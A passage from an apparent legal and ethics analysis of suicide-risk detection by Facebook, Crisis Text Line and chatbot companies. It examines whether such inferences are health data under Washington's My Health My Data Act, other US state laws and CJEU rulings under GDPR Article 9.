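Toomey, in *On Social Suicide Prevention, Don’t Let the Perfect be the Enemy*, thinks this asks too much. He once worked for a university police force, where welfare checks took up much of the night and most began with a report from a worried friend or relative. Those reports also miss people and raise false alarms, yet nobody requires the people who make them to comply with health privacy law. He argues that Facebook should be free to do the same thing if it does it somewhat better. The comparison is fair, but we can't tell whether Facebook did better without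 its missing data. The detector also adds police visits to those that friends already request, and unlike a friend, it scores everyone's posts.

A chatbot is closer to Alice than to Dave in that the user addresses it directly and it has to interpret the message to reply at all. Noticing a plain statement of suicidal intent therefore requires no extra monitoring, and answering it like small talk would be much like walking past Bob. This supports a duty to respond to what the user has just written. It offers much less support for searching months of old conversations for signs of risk, which is more like Dave's better cameras.

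### Police visits, silence and labels

Marks warns that a false alarm can be dangerous when it brings armed police. In January 2018, officers in Kansas shot and killed John Albers, a high school student, after a caller reported that he had threatened suicide on a video call. That May, officers entered the home of Chelsea Manning, a former army analyst, with guns drawn after people read worrying posts on Twitter. Neither case began with Facebook's detector, and they do not show how often a check goes wrong. But most flags can be false when a condition is rare, and if they are, checks will sometimes seriously harm people who were never suicidal. In some countries, a visit could also have led to prosecution. When Marks wrote in 2019, attempting suicide in Singapore was punishable by up to a year in prison.

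Detection might also make people stop writing about suicide. In 2017 a commentary in Fortune called for long-term studies of whether Facebook's system would discourage suicidal people from reaching out because they feared discovery. Many already hide suicidal thoughts from doctors because they fear forced treatment. The size of the effect online is uncertain, but it would affect the people the detector is supposed to find. It would also be hard to notice, because a company might assume that fewer flagged posts meant fewer people in distress.

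A suicide-risk label can affect a person after the crisis has passed. Marks describes how a mistaken hospital admission could leave a note of suicidal thoughts in a patient's permanent record, and how a doctor who later read it might withhold strong painkillers for fear of an overdose. An insurer that obtained a risk score might refuse to provide life insurance.

For this reason Marks opposed a proposal by the researchers Ian Barnett and John Torous. CBS News reported in 2019 that the two wanted Facebook to meet the standards of clinical research, including outside review and informed consent. They also suggested modeling each user's changing risk from that person's past posts. Marks objected in *Why Less Suicide Prediction on Social Media Is More* (The Regulatory Review, 2019) that Facebook would then have to keep a mental health profile of everybody. The model would still miss people who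 attempt suicide on impulse, because they may have posted no hint of it. OpenAI's safety summaries, which carry signs of risk from one conversation to the next, are a limited and temporary version of the same idea.

### Contextual integrity

Philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which she set out most fully in *Privacy in Context* (2010), offers a way to tell acceptable uses of information from unacceptable ones. It holds that privacy requires information to flow according to the norms of the setting where someone shared it, not that the information stay secret. A flow has a subject, a sender, a recipient, a type of information and a "transmission principle", the terms on which the information passes, such as in confidence. Changing any of these can break a norm. A patient who tells a doctor about a suicide attempt expects the doctor to inform a specialist,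 but not the patient's employer.

Someone who posts "goodbye" on Facebook is writing to friends, and most people would accept that a frightened friend may call the police. An alert in a real emergency therefore stays fairly close to existing norms, but routine scanning departs further from them. Facebook gave each post it scanned a score between 0 and 1, though the people posting had not addressed the company. It kept even scores too low for review for 30 days, and did not answer when Business Insider asked how long it kept the high ones (*Inside Facebook's suicide algorithm*, 2019).

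The Crisis Text Line case is clearer. People text the charity to get help, and software that moves a suicidal person up the queue serves that purpose. Loris was a new recipient that used the data for a different purpose, improving customer service, so sharing the data with it broke the norm even if no names left the charity.

The theory is hard to apply to chatbots. People use them as diaries, search engines and therapists, so it is unclear which norms apply, and a company that scans conversations for long enough may make scanning normal. Existing norms can also be bad, such as the taboo on talking about suicide at all. Nissenbaum answers that existing norms are only a starting point, and that a new practice may replace them if it better serves the purposes and values of the setting.

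People who tell a chatbot about their despair presumably want relief or help. Offering them a crisis line serves that purpose, but selling a risk label works against it, particularly if it makes people less candid. OpenAI called conversations with ChatGPT uniquely private when it explained why it did not refer self-harm cases to the police. That suggests a norm close to a therapist's, with confidentiality except in a narrow set of cases involving serious danger. People will still disagree about what a chatbot is for, but a company cannot settle that question just by getting users accustomed to its practices.

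### The right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who study the law and ethics of data at Oxford, start from the inference itself. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), they argue that EU data protection law gives people less control over what companies conclude about them than over the data they provide. Their proposed right covers "high-risk" inferences, which invade privacy or damage reputation and are hard to verify, but which companies use for important decisions. A company would have to justify such an inference in advance by showing:

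- why the data are an acceptable basis for it;
- why it is relevant and acceptable for the intended purpose or decision;
- that the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

The person could then challenge an inference that seemed unreasonable.

Facebook could probably have met the first two requirements, since a despairing post is a sensible reason to offer help. But it published nothing that would have met the third, which matters most when deciding whether to send the police. Crisis Text Line would also have had to justify how it ranked its queue. boyd admits that first messages do not always reveal who is most at risk, and that the signals can be biased. A ranking mistake can still leave someone waiting dangerously long, so the charity would need evidence that its ranking works better than answering people in order of arrival.

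The proposed right would hardly apply to Loris, because the company was using the conversations to build software, not to draw conclusions about the texters. Contextual integrity explains much better what was wrong with that use. For a chatbot, the right would require the company to produce the error rates that OpenAI left out of its weekly estimates, and would let users dispute a flag if they knew it existed.

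A company could test the reliability of its method on volunteers, under independent review, without following all its users. It would still need more data about those volunteers, because checking whether a flag was correct requires learning who later attempted suicide. Marks himself blames Facebook's likely inaccuracy on its lack of medical records. The US Department of Veterans Affairs has studied the results of its own program, which scans medical records for suicide risk and offers appointments to veterans at high risk. The New York Times reported preliminary findings of fewer deaths among participants than among other veterans, though the groups may have differed in other ways. Halsband and Heinrichs suggest that, instead of publishing its algorithm, a company could give a public authority access to it, as drug makers do when they test new medicines.

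### Anonymisation and terms of service

Crisis Text Line's defence relied mainly on anonymisation, which reduces but does not remove the risk that a label will follow someone. boyd acknowledges that a recipient might identify a texter even from scrubbed data, which is why the charity's contracts forbade attempts to do so. The privacy organisation EPIC (2022) supported sharing scrubbed data with academic researchers but thought that commercial use crossed an ethical line however well the charity scrubbed the data. WIRED's *The Real Harm of Crisis Text Line's Data Sharing* invites readers to imagine a reply explaining that their conversation will help a for-profit subsidiary build a customer support tool, and asks, "Would you keep texting?" Anonymisation does not address the objection of someone who would have stopped.

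Anonymisation could protect Facebook's users even less. The first reviewers saw posts without names, but the police need to know who a user is to check on them.

Both organisations also relied on their terms of service. A Facebook spokeswoman told Business Insider that "by using Facebook, you are opting into" the scanning. Celedonia and colleagues doubt that this is real consent, because users generally seem unaware that the system exists. boyd knew that nobody in crisis would read Crisis Text Line's terms, and Reierson adds that some texters were children. A link to the terms shows at most that a person could have learned about the practice.

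However, an emergency can justify acting without consent. Alice does not ask Bob's permission to speak to him. Toomey suspects that people who opted out of scanning would be more likely to be suicidal than those who opted in. If so, a voluntary system would miss many of the people it was meant to help. He also denies that anyone has a right to attempt suicide without interference. That claim is more contested. *Suicide, Social Media, and Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter for a handbook on the philosophy of suicide, argues that suicides differ in motives, meanings and ethics.

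Loris was not responding to an emergency, so Crisis Text Line could have asked people for permission weeks later, when they were calmer, and shared only the conversations of those who agreed. Having fewer conversations, and perhaps an unrepresentative set, would have inconvenienced Loris but would not have put anyone in danger.

### Helping now and keeping the inference

The duty to rescue can justify an inference while someone is in danger, but a company needs a further reason to keep that inference. Crisis Text Line uses its ranking to move texters up a queue, and no longer needs it once a volunteer has answered. Facebook would not explain to Business Insider why it kept suicide-risk scores that had led to no action.

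Some reuse of conversations is easier to defend than sharing them with Loris. Crisis Text Line used old conversations to train its counsellors, and boyd thought it would have been unethical not to, because the next person in crisis would get worse help. The data stayed within the service and was used for the same purpose, so most texters would probably have accepted this. Crisis Text Line then gave outside researchers scrubbed data under contract, and it modelled its agreement with Loris on that arrangement. Each step resembled the one before, but the benefit to people in crisis became less certain.

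Detectors improve by learning from stored cases, which is an argument against the simplest rule, forbidding all reuse. According to Card, Facebook's classifier learned to distinguish jokes about homework from real distress after engineers trained it on posts that users had reported and reviewers had judged harmless. If Facebook had deleted those posts immediately, more students who were only complaining about homework might have had a stranger assess whether they were suicidal.

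## Washington's My Health My Data Act: an inference defined as health data

The *Washington My Health My Data Act* (Washington State Legislature, 2023) requires a company to have a legal basis both to draw a mental health inference and to keep it. The act covers health information outside HIPAA, and most of its duties took effect in March 2024.

The Act applies to companies of any size that do business in Washington or aim products at people there, but not to government agencies. It protects Washington residents and anyone else whose health data a company collects in the state. Since the Act counts any kind of processing as collection, it might also protect a user in Texas whose messages pass through a data centre in Washington. The Act does not protect people acting as employees, so it may not cover someone who confides in a chatbot on an employer's account.

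### The message and the flag

The Act defines consumer health data as personal information that a company could reasonably trace to a particular person and that identifies their "past, present, or future physical or mental health status". It gives thirteen examples, including diagnoses, symptoms, medication and psychological treatment. The last covers inferences. It includes any information that a company processes to associate a person with one of the other twelve, if the information is "derived or extrapolated from nonhealth information", for instance by machine learning.

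The Washington attorney general's guidance on the Act illustrates this with shopping. A purchase of ordinary toiletries is not usually health data, but a pregnancy prediction score that a retailer derives from such purchases is. Similarly, a user might ask a chatbot for help with work emails at four in the morning for two weeks and never mention how they feel. Those requests are not health data, but a "possible mania" label that the company's software gives the account based on them is health data.

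The message "I haven't slept in a week and I cry on my commute" is different because it already describes the writer's health. In Terms.Law's *AI mental-health chatbots are the highest-risk product category under MHMDA*, a lawyer who advises app developers treats almost the same sentence as mere input and argues that the model's classification creates the health data record. That probably understates the Act's reach, because its list of examples includes symptoms, and a clinician would regard a week of sleeplessness and regular crying as symptoms. The text is therefore probably consumer health data from the moment the company receives it. A company could object that the parent of a newborn might write the same words, so they do not identify any health status.

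A flag reading "possible depression" fits the definition more clearly because it names a condition. The thirteen examples are not exhaustive, and a named condition attached to an account fits the general definition. A company might argue that the inference clause covers only conclusions from nonhealth information and that this flag came from health information, but that would not help it much because the flag would still fit the general definition.

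The Act covers a mental health flag as soon as a classifier produces it, because the Act's definition of "collect" includes "infer" and "derive". A company that scores a message and discards the score a second later has still collected consumer health data if the score indicates something about the writer's mental health.

Although a false label of depression does not, strictly speaking, identify a person's health status, the inference clause also covers information that a company uses to "associate" a person with a condition, and a false label does that too. Excluding false labels would be unworkable, because a company does not know which of its labels are false and so could not tell which ones the law protected.

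The label "none" is less clearly health data. It could count as a statement about someone's mental health, but then a suicide classifier would generate health data from almost every message it processes, including requests for recipes.

An anonymous counter falls outside the Act if nobody could reasonably link it to a person or device. The company must also take reasonable measures to prevent such linking, promise publicly not to re-identify the data, and bind any recipient to the same terms. But the classification that feeds the counter is still an inference about a particular account.

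### Consent, sale and deletion

A company may collect consumer health data only with consent for a specified purpose, or as far as necessary to provide a product or service the consumer has requested. When it relies on consent, it must obtain it beforehand and explain what it will collect, how it will use the data, who will receive them and how to withdraw consent. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. Facebook's argument that people opt into its suicide detector's scanning by using the site would therefore not establish consent in Washington.

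Sharing the data requires a separate consent, unless the sharing is also necessary for the service the consumer requested. Under the Act, passing data to a "processor", a contractor that follows the company's instructions, does not count as sharing if it is done for the purpose the company gave the consumer. A therapy app could therefore send messages to OpenAI to generate replies without getting a second consent. Terms.Law argues that the app would need one if the contract also let the model's developer train on those messages. The Act's wording supports this, since training future models is a different purpose from answering the user.

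The Act lets a company's staff and contractors see health data only if they need it for a purpose the person agreed to or a service the person requested. This could affect Project Lily, in which contractors rate ChatGPT's replies. Their ratings do not help the person whose conversation they are reading, so OpenAI would probably need that person's consent, unless its filter had made the text truly anonymous.

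To sell consumer health data, a company needs a signed authorisation that names the buyer, the specific data and the purpose of the sale. The authorisation expires after a year, and the company may not refuse service to people who decline to sign. Castic and Slater, in *Washington Marijuana Retailer Sued Under My Health My Data Act*, think such authorisations may be impractical to obtain on a website or app. The rule would come close to banning a chatbot company from selling risk labels to advertisers. "Sale" includes an exchange for anything of value. Crisis Text Line's licence to Loris, in which the charity held a share, might therefore have qualified if Loris could have linked the scrubbed transcripts to texters. The definition of "sale" excludes the transfer of data to a new owner in a merger or bankruptcy, provided the new owner complies with the Act.

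Consumers can ask a company whether it holds health data about them, see that data and get a list of the third parties that received it. Because flags count as health data, people can use these rights to discover flags they would otherwise never hear about. The company has 45 days to respond and can extend the deadline once by another 45 days.

If the consumer asks for deletion, the company must erase the data and tell everyone it shared the data with to do the same. It has up to six months to erase backups. The Act has no general exception for records a company wants to keep in case of a lawsuit. A user could therefore demand deletion of the record that would show the company had responded properly to a suicidal message.

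The Act does not give people all the protection that Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed. If a classifier wrongly labels someone suicidal, that person can have the label deleted, but cannot require the company to correct it or to show how often the classifier is wrong.

### Is safety detection necessary to the service?

Without consent, a company must show that detecting distress is necessary to provide what the user requested. The Act does not define "necessary", and it has no express exception for self-harm or medical emergencies.

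The company's case is strongest for the immediate reply, because a good reply would not overlook a plain statement of suicidal intent. Washington, like some other states, also requires companion chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts, and a court would hesitate to hold that another Washington law forbids this. But that duty does not obviously justify more than recognising the danger and referring the user to a crisis line.

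OpenAI's safety summaries, which carry signs of risk into later conversations, are harder to defend on this ground. The company could plausibly argue that a user who has left ChatGPT's memory on and asks about sleeping tablets needs an answer that takes account of what they wrote yesterday. But the summaries continue even when a user has turned memory off, and that user has arguably requested a service that does not use earlier conversations.

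The exception fits statistics and training even less well. OpenAI's weekly estimates of distress may be useful to the public, and stored cases may improve a detector, but the user would have received the same reply without them. A company would normally need consent to use health data in these ways. The Act does not apply to data used for public-interest research that an independent ethics board approves and monitors, which might cover some studies of how well detectors work.

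Alerts to other people are a form of sharing. With Trusted Contact, the user chooses a friend in advance, and the sign-up screen could obtain valid consent if it gave the required details. Consent is less straightforward for parental alerts, because the data concern the teenager and the Act has no rule on when a parent may consent for a child.

The Act makes it hard for a company to justify calling the police about a suicidal user, which the legislature may not have intended. A company may use and disclose health data to prevent or report illegal activity, though it must prove that this exemption applies. The exemption would cover reporting a threat to kill a colleague, but not reporting that a user may kill themselves, because suicide is not a crime in Washington. The company would have to argue that the user had requested a service that included the police visit, a weak argument if the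 user did not want one. An attorney general seems unlikely to sue over a successful rescue, but a lawsuit seems more likely if armed officers go to the wrong person's home.

A company could avoid much of this uncertainty by asking new users for permission to look for signs of distress. But some who refused might be people the detector was meant to find. Toomey raised this objection to a voluntary system on Facebook.

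### What a plaintiff must prove

The Washington attorney general and individuals can both enforce the Act through the state's Consumer Protection Act. Orrick's *First Lawsuit Filed Under Washington's My Health My Data Act* (2025) explains that an individual who sues must prove, among other things, an unfair or deceptive practice in trade or commerce. The My Health My Data Act meets part of this burden by declaring any violation unfair or deceptive and a matter of public interest. The plaintiff must still show that the violation injured their business or property.

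That requirement is a serious obstacle in a case about a mental health inference. The likely harm is embarrassment, fear or damage to a relationship, and Washington courts do not treat emotional distress alone as an injury to property. Terms.Law overlooks the need to prove an injury when it claims that every conversation with a chatbot that breaks the rules gives the user grounds to sue. A subscriber could argue that they paid for privacy they did not receive, but someone using a free account would have to show another kind of loss.

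One possible injury is the lost value of the data, but federal courts have ruled inconsistently on similar claims. In 2024 a federal court in Washington dismissed a consumer protection claim against the hospital operator Overlake because the plaintiff, who had shared health data with it, had not adequately alleged an injury to business or property, according to Inside Class Actions' *Washington Federal Court Dismisses Privacy Claims Involving Hospital Website* (2024). Later that year, in *Castillo v. Costco*, the federal court for western Washington accepted a theory that Orrick considers similar to lost data value. Neither decision interpreted the My Health My Data Act.

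A successful plaintiff can recover actual damages and legal fees, and the court may triple the damages up to $25,000. The attorney general can seek up to $7,500 per violation without finding a consumer who lost money, which makes state enforcement the larger threat to a company with many users in Washington.

### The lawsuits so far

No court has ruled on whether a chatbot's inference is consumer health data. No court had tested the Act's key terms in any setting by November 2026, according to *Understanding the Washington My Health My Data Act (MHMDA)*, a guide from Usercentrics, which sells consent software.

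The law firm Keller Rohrback brought the first case under the Act in February 2025, with its *Class Action Complaint* (2025) against Amazon. Amazon supplied advertising code that ran in the background of other companies' apps and, the complaint alleged, collected users' locations without their knowledge. Those locations could show, for example, that someone had visited a cancer clinic. The plaintiffs dropped their claims in May, and the case closed in June without a decision on the merits.

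Frankfurt Kurnit's *Amazon Faces Lawsuit Under Washington’s My Health My Data Privacy Law* noted that the complaint did not allege that Amazon had connected a location to an individual or identified any medical facility. The complaint alleged only that location data could reveal something about a person's health. A chatbot case might not share this weakness, because a user with proof of a stored flag could show that the company had already inferred something about the user's health.

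In November 2025 a proposed class action accused Uncle Ike's, a Seattle cannabis retailer, of using tracking pixels to send Google details of medical marijuana purchases and appointments. Tracking pixels are code that reports a visitor's actions to an advertising company. Castic and Slater consider this claim more developed than earlier ones, in which the Act seemed an afterthought. The plaintiffs allege that their medical privacy was invaded, that their information lost value, and that they did not receive the full value of the services they paid for, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Cannabis Retailer Sued Under My Health My Data Act*. If the court accepts any of these harms as an injury to property, later plaintiffs could use the same argument against a chatbot company.

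People suing chatbot companies have so far had laws other than the My Health My Data Act to choose from. The *Class Action Complaint* (2026) that accuses OpenAI of disclosing ChatGPT users' confidential information relies on federal wiretap law and California privacy law instead.

Washington's attorney general, Nick Brown, may bring the first case to settle the Act's meaning. In August 2026 he published the state's first report on data privacy, which recommends stronger protections and enforcement (WilmerHale, *Washington Attorney General Publishes First Data Privacy Report*, 2026). The report also lists weak consent and excessive collection of sensitive data among the office's priorities, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

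### Connecticut, Nevada and California

Connecticut and Nevada passed similar laws in 2023, but WilmerHale's *First Lawsuit Filed Under Washington's My Health My Data Act* (2025) notes that neither lets individuals sue. Their definitions also depend more on what the company does, since they cover data that a company uses to identify someone's health condition or status, whereas Washington's covers data that identify it. The commute message, unread in a log, is probably health data in Washington. In Connecticut and Nevada, it would become health data only when a classifier or reviewer used it to judge the writer's mental health. A flag for depression should count as health data in all three states.

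Connecticut's law handles emergencies better, because it lets a company take immediate steps to protect someone's life or physical safety when it has no other clear legal basis. CompliancePoint's *The Connecticut Privacy Law 2025 Enforcement Report* describes an amendment, effective 1 July 2026, under which consumers' right of access expressly includes inferences that a company has derived from their data.

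California reached a similar result earlier by interpreting its general privacy statute, the California Consumer Privacy Act. In Opinion No. 20-303, issued in March 2022, Attorney General Rob Bonta concluded that a consumer's right to know what a business holds about them covers inferences the business made itself, if they meet two conditions. The business must have drawn the inference from the kinds of personal information the statute lists, and must use it to create a profile of the consumer, which can include "psychological trends". The right applies whether the underlying facts came from the consumer, a data broker or a public record.

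The purpose of an inference therefore matters in California. A business that works out a customer's full postcode to deliver a parcel, then discards it, has not built a profile, while a lasting label of depression looks much more like a profile. A chatbot company might argue that a momentary suicide check, used only to display a helpline, is closer to the postcode. The opinion is persuasive but does not bind courts. It also allows a business to protect trade secrets, so a user could learn that the company had labelled them depressed without learning how the classifier reached that result.

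Washington's right to deletion is broader than California's. It covers health data *concerning* the consumer, including inferences, while California's covers information that a business collected *from* the consumer, which arguably excludes inferences the business made itself.

California law probably also explains OpenAI's statement that it does not process sensitive data to infer characteristics about users. Californians can limit how a business uses their sensitive information, except when the business does not collect or process it to infer characteristics about them. If a safety summary counts as such an inference, OpenAI may not be able to rely on this exception for it.

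### Utah's chatbot law and the bills of 2026

Utah regulates the product instead of defining a broad category of health data. Its HB 452, in force since May 2025, applies to "mental health chatbots". A chatbot qualifies if it holds conversations like those a person would have with a therapist, and if either its supplier presents it as able to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, or a reasonable person would believe that it can. A therapy app such as Ash would probably qualify, but ChatGPT in ordinary use probably would not, even if a user told it the same things.

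For the chatbots it covers, Utah's HB 452 forbids selling or sharing users' messages and identifiable health information, with a few exceptions, such as passing data to a contractor that the chatbot needs to function. It also restricts using their messages to select or tailor advertisements. It does not prohibit the supplier from drawing and keeping an inference. Someone who sent the commute message to a therapy app in Utah would have strong protection against its sale, but no right under the law to see or delete the resulting flag.

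The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (H 814, 2026), which the governor signed on 18 May, recognises a right to "mental and neural data privacy" but does not define the term, impose duties on companies or provide a remedy. It also does not require revocable consent for the use of sensitive data, although Hanson cites it as a law that does. An advisory council must propose definitions and any further protections by January 2027. A separate Vermont statute, Act 156, restricts therapy provided by AI alone, according to PPC Land's *Vermont bans AI-only therapy and tightens data broker rules*.

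New York's legislature passed the New York Health Information Privacy Act in January 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it that December, partly because of the breadth that would have brought inferences under the law. In her memo, quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *New York governor vetoes health information privacy act*, she warned of "potentially significant uncertainty" about what information the bill would regulate. The objection has some force for chatbots, because it is hard to say whether a message about poor sleep reveals a health condition. Krueger and Rosenthal (2025), in *Statement From Senator Liz Krueger And Assemblymember Linda Rosenthal On Governor's Veto*, accused Hochul of putting the interests of large technology companies ahead of New Yorkers' privacy.

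The two sponsors filed a revised bill, S9269, in February 2026. It expressly lists health-related inferences made through algorithms or machine learning (Morrison Foerster, *NYHIPA Returns in 2026*, 2026). It leaves enforcement to the attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 per violation. A company would need a person's authorisation to process health information unless the processing was "strictly necessary" for a listed purpose. The revised list includes developing and improving a product the person has requested, which might allow a chatbot company to train its suicide detector on flagged conversations without asking the people who wrote them.

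## The EU Court of Justice on health data that is only implied

Washington's Act explicitly includes inferences in its definition of health data. The GDPR's definition does not mention them, but the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) has interpreted the GDPR so broadly that it covers much of the same information and perhaps more. The Court has not yet ruled on a chatbot's inferences. Its main relevant judgments concern an official's spouse, visits to websites, orders from a pharmacy and a list of banned athletes, so applying them to a chatbot requires some argument.

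### Article 9 and its exceptions

The GDPR defines data concerning health as personal data related to someone's physical or mental health "which reveal information about his or her health status". Recital 35, part of the explanatory text before the law's articles, adds that this includes information about past and future health and disease risk, whatever its source.

Article 9 prohibits collecting, storing, using or otherwise processing health data and other special category data, such as data revealing religion or political opinions, unless an exception applies. A company also needs an ordinary legal basis under Article 6, which can be a contract with the user or the company's legitimate interests. Neither is an exception under Article 9, so a company cannot rely on the argument available in Washington that detecting distress is necessary for the service the user requested.

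| Exception in Article 9 | What it requires | Could it cover distress detection? |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit consent | Agreement to one or more specified purposes | Yes, but users can refuse or withdraw |
| Vital interests | A threat to someone's life, and a person who is physically or legally unable to consent | Perhaps in a rare emergency, but hardly for scanning everyone |
| Substantial public interest | A proportionate EU or national law with safeguards | Only if such a law exists; a Californian duty to detect does not count |
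| Health care | A professional bound by secrecy who is responsible for the data | Perhaps for a clinic's chatbot |
| Data the person has manifestly made public | A clear choice to publish | Not for a private chat |

The exception for vital interests usually won't cover suicide risk, because it applies only when a person is unable to consent, and someone typing to a chatbot can usually answer a request for consent. A person in severe psychosis might be unable to consent, but the company would have to infer the psychosis before it could rely on the exception. With so few exceptions available, it is not surprising that Facebook left out the EU when it extended its suicide detector to other countries.

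### Three rulings on indirect information

*Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), a judgment usually called *OT*, arose from a Lithuanian anti-corruption law. The law required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published most of each declaration online. The commission accused one director of not filing one. Since declarations named the official's spouse or partner, a reader could often work out the official's sexual orientation. The Lithuanian court asked the Court of Justice whether publishing such a name counted as processing special category data.

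Article 9 of the GDPR could be read as excluding health data that is only implied. It covers data "revealing" political opinions but data "concerning" health or sexual orientation, and "concerning" might require a more direct link. The CJEU rejected this distinction, partly because the GDPR's definition of health data itself uses the word "reveal". It held that Article 9 covers data that can disclose a person's sexual orientation indirectly, through comparison or deduction. The case was not about health, but the court's reasoning about the word "concerning" relies on the definition of health data, so it applies directly to health data.

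In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the CJEU considered browsing data. Facebook collected information about its users' visits to other websites and apps, linked it to their accounts and used it for purposes including advertising. Germany's competition authority had objected to this in 2019, and a German court asked whether Article 9 applied when the other sites related to sensitive subjects. The CJEU answered that it did if the data could reveal sensitive information, and that a visit might be enough even if the user typed nothing. A visit to a support forum for people with bipolar disorder would be a likely example. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether Facebook's data revealed such information.

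In the Meta judgment, the Court also held that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. The Court interpreted the exception for data "manifestly made public" narrowly. Users must have explicitly chosen to make the data available to an unlimited number of people, and typing to a chatbot in private does not meet that requirement.

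The Court also considered vital interests, which can be a legal basis under Article 6 as well. It formally ruled that collecting and linking data as Facebook did cannot in principle be necessary to protect anyone's life, and the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency reproduces that ruling in *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023). A chatbot company that checks only its own conversations for suicide risk has a better case than Facebook had, but it would still have to meet the stricter vital-interests condition in Article 9.

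The third case began as a dispute between two German pharmacists. The owner of the Lindenapotheke sold pharmacy-only medicines on Amazon, and a competitor sued because customers had not consented to the use of their health data. Advocate General Szpunar, who advised the Court, thought that orders for the medicines that need no prescription were not health data. According to Bird & Bird's *Feeling unwell after the CJEU's Lindenapotheke decision*, he accepted that data can reveal health indirectly but believed that whether it counts as health data should depend on the context. Without a prescription naming the patient, he reasoned, one could not conclude that the medicine was for the buyer rather than a partner or a child.

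The Court disagreed. According to the press release on the *Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23* (2024), an order connects an identifiable person with a medicine and its uses. It does not matter that the medicine is only probably for the customer, or that it may be for someone else. The seller must therefore ask for explicit consent even for medicines sold without a prescription.

### The doping case of 2026

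In July 2026 the CJEU put some limits on this broad test. Austria's anti-doping bodies publish the names of athletes they ban, and four athletes demanded that their names be removed. In its *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2026), the Court repeated that data count as health data if they can reveal someone's health through deduction. But it held that the fact that an athlete was banned for doping is not normally health data. The name of the substance found in the athlete's body is generally not health data either, unless it can reveal something about the athlete's health when combined with other information, for example if the athlete took the substance for a particular medical condition without applying for an exemption.

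Naming a substance was enough to make information health data in the pharmacy case, but generally is not enough here. The most likely explanation for the difference is that people usually buy medicine because somebody is ill, while athletes usually take banned substances to win. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) concludes that context determines whether information is health data, which brings the Court closer to its Advocate General's position in the pharmacy case than it was in 2024.

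### Why a wrong inference still counts

Suppose that a classifier labels the person who wrote about crying on the commute "possible depression", but the writer is the exhausted parent of a newborn and not depressed. Article 9 still covers the label, because under the Meta judgment it applies whether or not the information is correct. The company could not avoid it by arguing that a false label reveals nothing. Article 9 also applies even though the label says only "possible". The pharmacy could not be certain whom its medicines were for, and the Court held that a probability was enough. Since the source of the information is irrelevant, it makes no difference that the label came from software and not from a psychiatrist.

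This result makes sense because the CJEU justified the broad reading by the serious risks that processing sensitive data creates for people, and a false label can create such risks too. Treating the label as personal data about the writer also lets the writer use the GDPR's right to have inaccurate data corrected, which Washington's Act does not provide.

A label such as "possible depression" is in one respect an easier case than any the Court has decided, because the chatbot company has already drawn the conclusion and written it down. Readers of the Lithuanian declarations had to draw it themselves. The doping judgment should not change this, because it concerned facts that may or may not point to an illness, and the label names one.

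The company's best argument is that its label describes a message rather than the user. If a user pastes in a bleak song lyric and the classifier labels it "suicidal content", the label may not reflect the user's state of mind. This argument is plausible if the system uses the label only to choose its next reply and then discards it. It is much less plausible if the company stores the label on the user's account or alerts a parent, because the company is then treating the message as evidence about the user.

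### If every hint counts

The objection to the Court's approach is that it could make nearly all conversation sensitive data. Someone who mentions a divorce, a skipped lunch or a marathon provides some evidence about their health, and a capable language model can combine many such remarks. Under Washington State law, requests for help with work emails at four in the morning are not health data, but a "possible mania" label based on them is. Under the CJEU's test, the requests themselves might also be health data, because they could reveal something about the user's health.

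Under the Meta judgment, Article 9 also applies to a whole set of data if the set contains even one sensitive item and the company cannot separate sensitive from ordinary data when it collects them. A chatbot company cannot know what a user will type next, so one sentence about panic attacks in a long conversation about tax could, on a literal reading, bring the whole conversation under Article 9. To separate the sensitive sentences, the company would have to scan everything for signs of illness, which is the kind of inference the law is supposed to restrict.

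Consent solves only part of the problem. A user who writes "my sister has stopped eating" provides health data about the sister, and the Court has made clear that data about other people count too. The user can consent only to the company's use of their own data. If every chatbot, shop and search engine has to ask for explicit consent to process health data, people will probably agree without reading, as many already do with cookies.

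Lawyers made similar complaints well before the doping case. Truth on the Market's *The CJEU's Decision in Meta's Competition Case* (2023) found little guidance in the Meta judgment on when browsing data become sensitive, and Baker McKenzie's *Sensitive data under the CJEU's spotlight* says that distinguishing ordinary from sensitive data is a key challenge for businesses. In the pharmacy case, the Court relied on the aim of a high level of protection, which the legal site datenrecht.ch calls data protection law's "all-purpose weapon". This criticism has some merit, since that aim would support almost any extension of the law.

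The doping judgment answers part of the objection by showing that data does not count as health data just because someone could theoretically guess at a person's health from it. A request for help with an email at four in the morning is probably not health data by itself. But the Court did not say how likely an inference has to be, so companies will have to guess whether a message about poor sleep counts. The objection is much weaker against flags, because a company can easily tell that a field called "suicide risk" contains health data.

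### Does the company's purpose matter?

Article 9 could be limited to cases where a company intends to learn something sensitive. A classifier that looks for depression in a diary entry about depression would then be processing health data, but a spelling checker run on the same entry would not. Connecticut and Nevada have chosen something close to this rule. Szpunar did not go that far, but according to Härting's *The handling of sensitive data in online shops*, he would have considered all the circumstances of the processing as well as the content of the data. Those circumstances would naturally include the company's purpose.

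Under the Meta judgment, whether data counts as health data does not depend on the company's purpose in processing it. A company chooses its purposes and can change them, and a leaked diary entry embarrasses its writer as much if it came from a spelling checker as if it came from a mental health app. Stored text can also be used for purposes nobody had when the company collected it, such as a lawsuit or a sale.

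Yet in the doping judgment, the Court told the Austrian court to consider "all the circumstances" of the publications, which leaves companies some room to argue about context. They might argue that a message about poor sleep reveals nothing about health while it is unread in a log. This argument is weak if the general test is what the data *can* reveal, because anyone who reads the log later could draw the inference. A company's use of the data may still show what the data reveal. If it runs a depression classifier on every user who mentions poor sleep, it can hardly maintain that poor sleep has nothing to do with health.

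On either view in this dispute, Article 9 would apply to a company that deliberately looks for distress, because the company intends to learn about its users' mental health. The article still covers the data if the company has a good aim, such as preventing suicide, although that aim may help it meet one of the exceptions.

### The fines against Replika and Character.AI

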